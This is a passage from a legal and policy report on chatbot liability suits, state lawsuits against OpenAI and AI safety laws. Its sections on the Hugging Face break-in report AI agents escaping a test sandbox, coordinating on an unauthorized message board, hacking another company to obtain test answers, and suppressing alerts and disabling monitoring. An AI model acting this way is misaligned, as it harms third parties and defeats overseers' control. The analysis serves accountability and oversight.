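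Courts may look at one feature at a time instead of deciding whether a chatbot as a whole is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a trend toward asking whether a particular warning, default setting or safeguard works like part of a traditional product. A missing age check would fit that approach well. A chatbot's words are harder to classify because the company does not write each sentence, but its training decisions determine how the model tends to answer. Judges could separate a social media app's design from what other users posted, but this is harder with a chatbot because a dangerous response may be the clearest evidence of a defective design.

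These lawsuits put pressure on companies even if the companies eventually win. Chambers points out that a defendant may have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments long before a court decides the main legal question.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character.AI and Google also argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. If courts agreed, families would find it much harder to hold a company liable for what its chatbot told someone, and a judge might be unable to order the company to change the chatbot's responses. Conway did not accept the argument at that stage. She wrote that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM", or large language model, should count as speech (Brittain, 2025).

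Conway left the question open for later in the case, and the settlement then ended the chance of an appeals court reviewing her reasoning. The companies' argument has some force because people have a right to receive information as well as to speak, and a rule that made developers liable for every harmful sentence could lead them to refuse to discuss suicide, medicine or religion at all. But constitutional protection has limits even for human speech. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit over false accusations that a Google chatbot allegedly made about him (Claims Journal (2026)). A court could therefore treat chatbot output as speech and still hold a company liable for some of it.

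### Did a chatbot cause a death?

OpenAI's main factual defense in the Raine case is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. The company says he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also argues that he broke its terms of use, which prohibited minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm.

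In California, a family has to show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a trivial one, but not that it was the only cause. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide because they treated it as an independent act. They have made exceptions, such as when a hospital knew that a patient was at risk and failed to take reasonable care.

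A jury could see the more than 100 referrals to help as a sign that the safeguards worked at least part of the time. The referrals also suggest that OpenAI's system repeatedly detected the danger, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The chat records give both sides far more evidence than they would have in most suicide cases, where much of what a person heard and thought is lost. Still, neither researchers nor a jury can observe what would have happened if the person had never used a chatbot.

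The answers to these three questions affect how much companies could lose in future suits. If OpenAI loses on all of them, families would be compensated for more of the harm they suffer, and OpenAI would have a financial reason to adopt more expensive safeguards. If OpenAI wins only on causation, a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would make little difference in most suicide cases.

### Secret settlements

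Garcia's case could have been the first to resolve some of these questions, but in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with her and with families in states including Colorado, Texas and New York. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

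Having Google as a defendant probably made a settlement more valuable to the families. Character.AI is a fairly small company that might not have been able to pay several large verdicts. Google had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a $2.7 billion deal in 2024. The families argued that Google shared responsibility, and Conway had refused to dismiss Google from the case.

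A family can have good reasons to settle privately. It receives money sooner and avoids the risk of losing on an untested legal theory. It also avoids a trial in which the company's lawyers would examine a dead child's mental health, friendships and private messages. It is unreasonable to expect grieving parents to turn down compensation to set a precedent for others.

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI's app was defective, so other families have to argue the point from the beginning. Insurers also cannot use the settlement amount to price the risk for the next AI developer.

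The settlement also gives the public no safety terms to enforce. Character.AI announced its ban more than two months before the settlement, so the settlement did not create it. The company might have promised the families that it would keep the ban, but nobody else would know about that promise.

One compromise would be to keep the settlement payment secret but publish any promises about safety. A 1990 Florida law voids agreements to conceal a "public hazard", though a court would have to decide whether it applies to a chatbot. Plaintiffs' lawyers could also insist on publication, but a company might then offer less money, and the lawyers' first duty is to the family they represent.

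OpenAI would find it harder to end its cases quietly, because 33 plaintiffs with several sets of lawyers are suing it in one proceeding. It could still settle each case just before it reaches a jury, as TikTok and Snap did in Los Angeles. That would get expensive as more people sued but could postpone a verdict on ChatGPT for years.

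## Can states' lawsuits reach dangers inside AI laboratories?

A state can sue a company over a dangerous practice before it injures any users, which a family generally cannot do. California tried this on November 16, 2026, when it sued OpenAI over tests in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine other states had already sued OpenAI, and Oregon sued a day later, but mostly over harm to ChatGPT users. No court has yet decided whether state law applies to what a company does inside its own laboratory. OpenAI had made many changes before California sued, so the suit is more likely to affect whether changes last than whether they are made.

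### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents on computers it had tried to seal off from the internet, and it switched off some of the safeguards used in its public models, which would have hidden their full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and some agents declined to take part. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

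The attack did much less damage than it could have. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data before Hugging Face detected and stopped them. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on July 21.

The legal cases depend partly on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July its security staff responded to an outage caused by agents, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. OpenAI also found that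 the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had tuned that system with hindsight, so an older version might have done worse, but in July the company was not running its monitors on these tests at all.

### What OpenAI changed before California sued

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What states were doing |
|---|---|---|
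| July 21–29 | Disclosed its role, tightened controls, shut down the main model involved and arranged an outside review | Several had been investigating OpenAI on a wide range of topics since June |
| August 18 | Announced a two-week pause in some training | Fifteen attorneys general had demanded answers two weeks earlier |
| August 26 | Published a technical report, required monitoring of more training and tests, and began tightening its rules on who can stop a run | Alabama had announced a subpoena two days earlier |
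| September 28 | Published guidelines on the safety evidence it should have before training continues | California's investigation had become public early that month |
| November 9 | Introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads | Eight states had sued in October |
| November 16 | Announced the pilot that lets four outside organizations examine its work from inside | California sued the same day |

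The break-in itself best explains OpenAI's July steps. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was already imposing strict controls that slowed its research. By July 29 it had also arranged for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. The states' earlier inquiry predated the break-in; Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported it in June. *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) reported a new inquiry by 15 Republican attorneys general on August 4. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall, who had joined that inquiry, then issued his own subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The subpoena cannot explain why OpenAI published a technical report two days later, because the company had promised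 one in July, but it may have affected how much the report revealed.

California's influence is harder to date. The press reported its investigation in early September, but Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting. Private questions from his office could therefore have influenced even the early steps. Bonta had also cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement that requires, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. This appears to be the committee that OpenAI said it was briefing on its new controls in July.

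OpenAI would probably have made some of the changes without any investigator, since its own safety framework required more protection for its upcoming model Astra. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman telling a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not reliably do what their developers intended. The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, it had described pausing another unreleased model that had escaped from its test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

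By the fall there were too many pressures to separate their effects. On September 4, three state legislators called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Later that month, a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the break-in (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* could be a response to any of these pressures or to what its own staff had learned. The outside pilot must have taken weeks to arrange, so California's filing that day did not cause it, although OpenAI may have known that a suit was coming.

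### California's complaint

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and that the company's conduct is a public nuisance.

California alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in an environment with known weaknesses, and that it ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number alone does not show how serious the other incidents were, because looking up a forbidden web page and breaking into a company could each count as one incident.

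Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. He cites the company's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, discovery could settle this dispute. It could also produce the records of those 80 incidents, which may be more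 useful to the public than any penalty.

California wants the court to prohibit the unfair practices, return money that people and organizations lost, take the profits that OpenAI made from the practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), it also said the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. There is good evidence that other labs have this problem. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that Anthropic's models entered the live systems of three organizations during similar tests. METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehavior by AI agents across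 all the major companies, according to The Decoder. But a practice can be unreasonable even if the whole industry follows it. In a 1932 case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without radios even though few tugs had them.

California's choice of claims also means the state does not have to prove intent under the main federal hacking law, which is a problem when an AI agent acts on its own. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can instead challenge OpenAI's decision to run the tests as it did.

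### Is an unsafe laboratory a public nuisance?

Public nuisance is an old legal claim that states first used against problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. The state doesn't have to show that the victim was a customer or that OpenAI sold a defective product, and a court can act against a danger before the worst has happened. Storing explosives in a city, for example, is a standard case of public nuisance even if they haven't gone off.

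Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its pills after selling them. This objection is weaker against California's suit, because OpenAI ran the tests itself and could have stopped them at any time. It would apply better to Florida's nuisance claim over ChatGPT, an approach that The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls unusual.

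California will find it harder to show that the public at large was affected, because the agents broke into one company's platform and OpenAI can argue that it has since fixed the weaknesses they used. The state answers that OpenAI's practices still endanger critical infrastructure and institutions. To prove that, the state will need evidence about OpenAI's current tests as well as those in July.

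### The other states' suits

| Suit | Main subject | Legal basis | Testing inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1 | Harm to ChatGPT users, especially children | Deception, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance | Filed before the break-in, but alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings |
| Eight states, October 14 | False claims of safety, and collection of children's data | Mainly consumer-protection law, with privacy claims in some states | Cited as evidence; Iowa makes it a separate claim |
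| California, November 16 | Tests of dangerous models | Unfair competition and public nuisance | The main subject |
| Oregon, November 17 | Claims that ChatGPT is safe for children | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Not a main subject |

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its suit makes ten claims against Altman personally and five OpenAI companies, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. Florida also wants a ruling that OpenAI breached a duty of care to the state's consumers, according to EPIC. Naming Altman could get his attention where a claim on the company's money would not, if the court lets the claims against him proceed.

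The October plaintiffs were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. But each state sued in its own courts, so different judges may reach different conclusions about the same statements. The states use the break-in mainly to show that OpenAI's technology is less safe than it claimed. Iowa goes further with a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents, but OpenAI would probably object to an Iowa judge deciding how it runs experiments in California.

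Oregon accuses OpenAI of misleading parents and asks for stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026). Attorney General Dan Rayfield told reporters that no specific incident in Oregon led to the suit (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). The claim is about what OpenAI told Oregonians, so the state can bring it without a local victim.

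OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers on October 30 (*Safety*, OpenAI's list of its announcements), 16 days after the eight states sued. The suits may have sped up the announcement, although private families had been pressing the company on the same subject for over a year. Oregon alleges that OpenAI's recent version of ChatGPT for teenagers has safeguards that are easy to bypass, and that it did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm.

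### How much is $2,500 per violation?

The penalty California seeks could range from a few thousand dollars to more than OpenAI could easily pay, depending on what the court counts as a violation.

| What the court counts | Violations | Penalty at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
| Losses of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
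| Automated actions in the attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| Messages and files that agents exchanged | 70,000 | $175 million |
| Californians who saw one misleading statement, if there were 10 million | 10 million | $25 billion |

The law penalizes business practices, so a judge may be reluctant to treat every message between agents as a separate violation. There is more support for counting violations by the number of people a false statement reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had charged $1,250 per violation, based largely on how often the company had distributed misleading material. In New Mexico's privacy case against Meta, which is separate from its child-safety case, a similar count led to the $25 billion penalty of October 2026. However, $2,500 per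 violation is a maximum, and California judges can consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was and what the defendant can afford.

As a deterrent, the penalty is poorly matched to the danger. If the judge counts incidents or agents, it would be trivial next to the cost of pausing a large training run for two weeks. It could be enormous if the judge counts readers, but it would then grow with the audience rather than with the risk of the experiment. That would give the company more reason to be careful about its blog posts than about its test computers. The court orders that California wants could therefore matter more for safety than the penalties.

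### How a safety promise becomes a legal claim

No law required OpenAI to make most of its promises about safety, but consumer-protection law prohibits a company from misleading the public with them. The details differ by state. In general, an attorney general has to show four things:

1. The company made the statement to the public as part of its business.
2. The statement was specific enough to be true or false.
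3. It was false or misleading.
4. It was likely to matter to a reasonable customer.

A state's case is much easier than a private fraud claim because the state usually doesn't have to find a person who believed the statement and lost money.

OpenAI might contest the first point by arguing that a post about AI risk is part of public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2002. Nike had publicly defended working conditions in the factories that made its shoes, and an activist sued under the Unfair Competition Law, claiming that the statements were false. The court held that they were commercial speech because Nike was describing its own operations to people who might buy its products. OpenAI's statements about its laboratory also appear to describe its own operations to potential customers.

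The second point rules out many slogans. The October suits challenge the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", which OpenAI can dismiss as praise that any company gives its products. OpenAI's age rules are easier to test. It admits users from the age of 13 with a parent's consent, and Oregon alleges that it often fails to confirm that consent.

A statement is harder to prove false when it is a promise. A company does not lie merely by failing to do what it once intended. The state has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or later falsely implied that it was keeping it. The eight states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, but OpenAI says it is honoring that pledge, and the period the pledge covers has not ended.

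California also has to match each statement to the activity it describes. OpenAI deliberately left some of its usual safeguards out of the July tests. That would contradict an assurance that it protects all its systems, including experimental ones, but not an assurance about the public version of ChatGPT.

On the fourth point, parents clearly care whether a chatbot is safe for their children. It is less obvious that ordinary subscribers choose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI isolates its experiments. Businesses that let OpenAI's agents into their systems have more reason to care about that isolation.

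Even a complete victory on deception would have a limited effect inside the laboratory, because a company can stop deceiving people by correcting its statements without changing its conduct. Agents would still have broken into Hugging Face's systems if OpenAI had described its tests honestly. To make the tests safer, California needs to win on nuisance or on its argument that the testing itself was unfair or unlawful.

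### Do these suits teach companies to promise less?

If a state can sue for billions of dollars over a safety promise, a company's lawyers will want it to promise as little as possible. Many AI safety frameworks are already vague. California's suit also gives companies a reason to disclose less, because much of its evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes, according to KQED.

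Staying silent can also hurt a company. Customers and investors may want assurances before they trust its agents, and California is suing OpenAI partly for withholding information. But a better answer is for the law to require the statements. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so they can't escape it by publishing nothing. It also prohibits misleading statements about whether they comply. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used the law to accuse OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for (Fortune, 2026).

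A company can still publish a vague framework unless the law also specifies what the framework must contain. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The law requires reports of incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED found that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI voluntarily explained what had happened, and California then quoted its explanations against the company.

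States could reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that promptly report incidents. In American aviation, pilots who quickly report an unintentional violation to a program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI company could get the same treatment for an incident it reports in full, but not for one it hides or for a danger it knew about and left in place.

### Could a judge supervise a laboratory?

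An injunction has to tell a company what to do clearly enough that the company can obey it and the court can recognize a violation, so a judge can't simply order OpenAI to be safe. Few judges know how to contain an AI agent, and the state's lawyers may not know much more. Bonta was still building an AI accountability program in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

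The court could use rules OpenAI already has, though. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. When the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI can change either rule at any time. If California won or settled, a judge could make them binding, and OpenAI would then need the court's permission to weaken them. This would do more to make OpenAI's response last than any of the penalties are likely to.

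But an order could also require OpenAI to keep using a method after it has stopped working. OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on reading what a model writes as it reasons, and its own research suggests that more capable models are harder to supervise. An order could instead set a goal, such as detecting an escape within a certain time, and let OpenAI choose the method. Someone would then have to test whether OpenAI was meeting the goal.

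Courts have handled that problem in prisons and police departments by appointing monitors, and Meta's settlement relies on an auditor. The outside review of the Hugging Face break-in suggests what a monitor or auditor would need at an AI company. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on one week in July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI agreed to that access but could have refused it. A court's expert could return repeatedly, see the other incidents and tell the judge if the company refused access.

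METR has proposed that companies keep systematic logs of agents' misbehavior and that independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the investigations. This proposal would suit a court order well, because the judge would only have to decide whether OpenAI had kept the log and let the investigators in. It would also help with dangers nobody has thought to write a rule about. It could not fix the main weakness of lawsuits in this area, which is that they usually follow an incident, and the first serious incident might be a catastrophe.

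An order would also bind only OpenAI. Anthropic's agents have escaped during tests too, and a rival that no state has sued could keep testing under weaker rules while OpenAI paused to investigate an alert. OpenAI will probably argue that this would put it at an unfair disadvantage, a concern that also influenced the judge in New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta. OpenAI has already said that it wants to work with California on standards "for the entire industry".

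## What do AI safety laws add to lawsuits and pledges?

A law can require every company it covers to publish its safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. A pledge leaves these steps to the company, and a lawsuit usually starts after something has gone wrong. In four laws, legislators have so far required a lot of disclosure but let companies choose most of their own safeguards.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Start |
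|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
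| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Have a suicide protocol, disclose that the chatbot is AI, protect known minors | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | January 1, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Document models; assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful ones | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |

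### SB 53: companies write rules and must follow them

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of experts to study the subject. Their report became the basis of SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 then lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the tech industry.

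The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects model weights. The law does not set a level of acceptable risk or list required safeguards, so a company with a vague framework has little to comply with.

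A company can also weaken its framework without anyone's approval. The law only requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to drop a safeguard quietly.

A large developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments, by the day it releases the model. The White House commitments had no such deadline.

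Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The public will see only anonymous yearly summaries of these incidents, starting in 2027. Employees who manage such risks can report dangers to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

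The penalties are small for companies of this size. Fines alone would justify buying the $40 million safeguard from the earlier deterrence example only if a company expected at least 40 maximum penalties a year without it.

### Compliance with SB 53 in its first year

The two leading developers responded by writing new documents. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Anthropic had published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The duty to comply applies to the framework that a company publishes under the law, so Anthropic could drop its promise to pause from the voluntary policy in February 2026 without breaking SB 53, provided its compliance framework did not contain the same promise.

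The clearest allegation of a breach concerns OpenAI's framework, in which the company said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had accused OpenAI of an earlier breach in February, found no such tiers in the safety reports for three releases between June and September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

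OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face break-in had made most urgent.

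If the allegation is right, OpenAI broke a rule it wrote itself and could have worded differently. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. Only the attorney general can seek one, so the Midas Project cannot take its allegation to court under this law.

In Attorney General Rob Bonta's main case, the November suit over the break-in, the cover of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, but SB 53 would penalize that only if the policies were part of the published framework.

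The break-in also exposed a gap in incident reporting. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth kind involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

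OpenAI was testing its models' hacking rather than their honesty, so a state lawyer could have argued that this exception did not apply. But the state would still have had to show deception and a higher risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the break-in fell below the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, said choosing the narrower one had been a mistake.

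OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It called for amendments to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI was under investigation, which gave it reason to look cooperative. It had also just taken on the burden of tighter controls, and a stricter law would make its rivals do the same.

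One defense of SB 53's modest demands is that legislators do not yet know which safeguards work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the law as a way to collect the evidence that later rules will need. The report urges California to build its capacity to assess models and to make sure it hears about enough serious incidents. The argument is reasonable, though some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports. It also depends on the state checking what companies tell it, and the first official summaries are not due until 2027.

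### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amendments, which bring the act closer to SB 53, on March 27, 2026.

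The amendments to New York's RAISE Act set the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million, the same as California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but doesn't require outside audits or include whistleblower protections (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, including those from companies based elsewhere (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

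New York mainly adds a regulator that can write rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the act, and the attorney general can enforce some of the act's requirements (Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). Large developers will pay fees toward oversight. If the office uses its power to specify what a framework must contain, it could fix the kind of vagueness that weakens SB 53 without a new law. It could also do very little, and there will be no evidence of compliance until after the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

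### SB 243: rules for companion chatbots

*California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2025) summarizes more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in the fall of 2025, including SB 243. That law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation, but not ordinary customer-service bots. It could also cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT if people can use the assistant as a companion.

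The operator must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have and publish a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging minors to engage in sexual conduct.

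Because the protections depend on what a company "knows", a company that never checks ages can more easily say that it did not know a user was 14. OpenAI introduced age prediction in the month the law took effect. The law does not require companies to use age prediction, but using it makes that defense harder and so brings more users under the protections.

SB 243 is the only one of the four laws that gives injured people their own claim for damages. They are guaranteed at least $1,000 per violation, which helps people whose loss is hard to measure. They can also ask for a court order and recover their lawyers' fees. A family suing over a death would usually claim much more than the minimum, but it could use the law to avoid arguing about whether the company needed a suicide protocol.

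It is hard to find a safety change that SB 243 clearly caused. In December 2024, Character.AI announced that it would show users a notice after an hour of use. Ten months later, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires a notice only every three hours. The company had also closed open-ended chats to minors before the law took effect. SB 243 may matter more because it sets a minimum that companies cannot later abandon and covers newer services that families have not yet sued. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Those figures could show how often people in distress turn to chatbots, but not how many the referrals helped.

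### The EU AI Act and its voluntary code

The EU combined binding duties with a voluntary way to meet them. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how their models work and to have a copyright policy. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

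The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that summer, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the act. A company that refuses must still meet the act's duties and show how it does so, whereas a company that left the chemical industry's Responsible Care program was no longer bound by its codes.

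The European Commission could not fine anyone over these rules in their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. That is 600 times the most California can fine a company for one violation of SB 53.

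The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the requests show that the office expects providers to have drafted their documents, appointed a representative and either signed the code or met the requirements of its three chapters in another way. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents such providers and had found the office very cooperative before the requests. The end of the grace period therefore changed what companies have to prove, though no fines are publicly known.

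The office's limited capacity is a weakness. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on others' models.

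The EU has also postponed a large part of the act. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. They will now reportedly start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. National governments will enforce most of these rules, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be its contact. But the amendments that delayed these rules also added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

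A fixed start date therefore doesn't guarantee that a law will take effect on time. The airbag rule was delayed for much longer. But European legislators had to vote for their delay in public, while an AI company can postpone a voluntary safeguard within hours.

### How laws borrow from lawsuits and pledges

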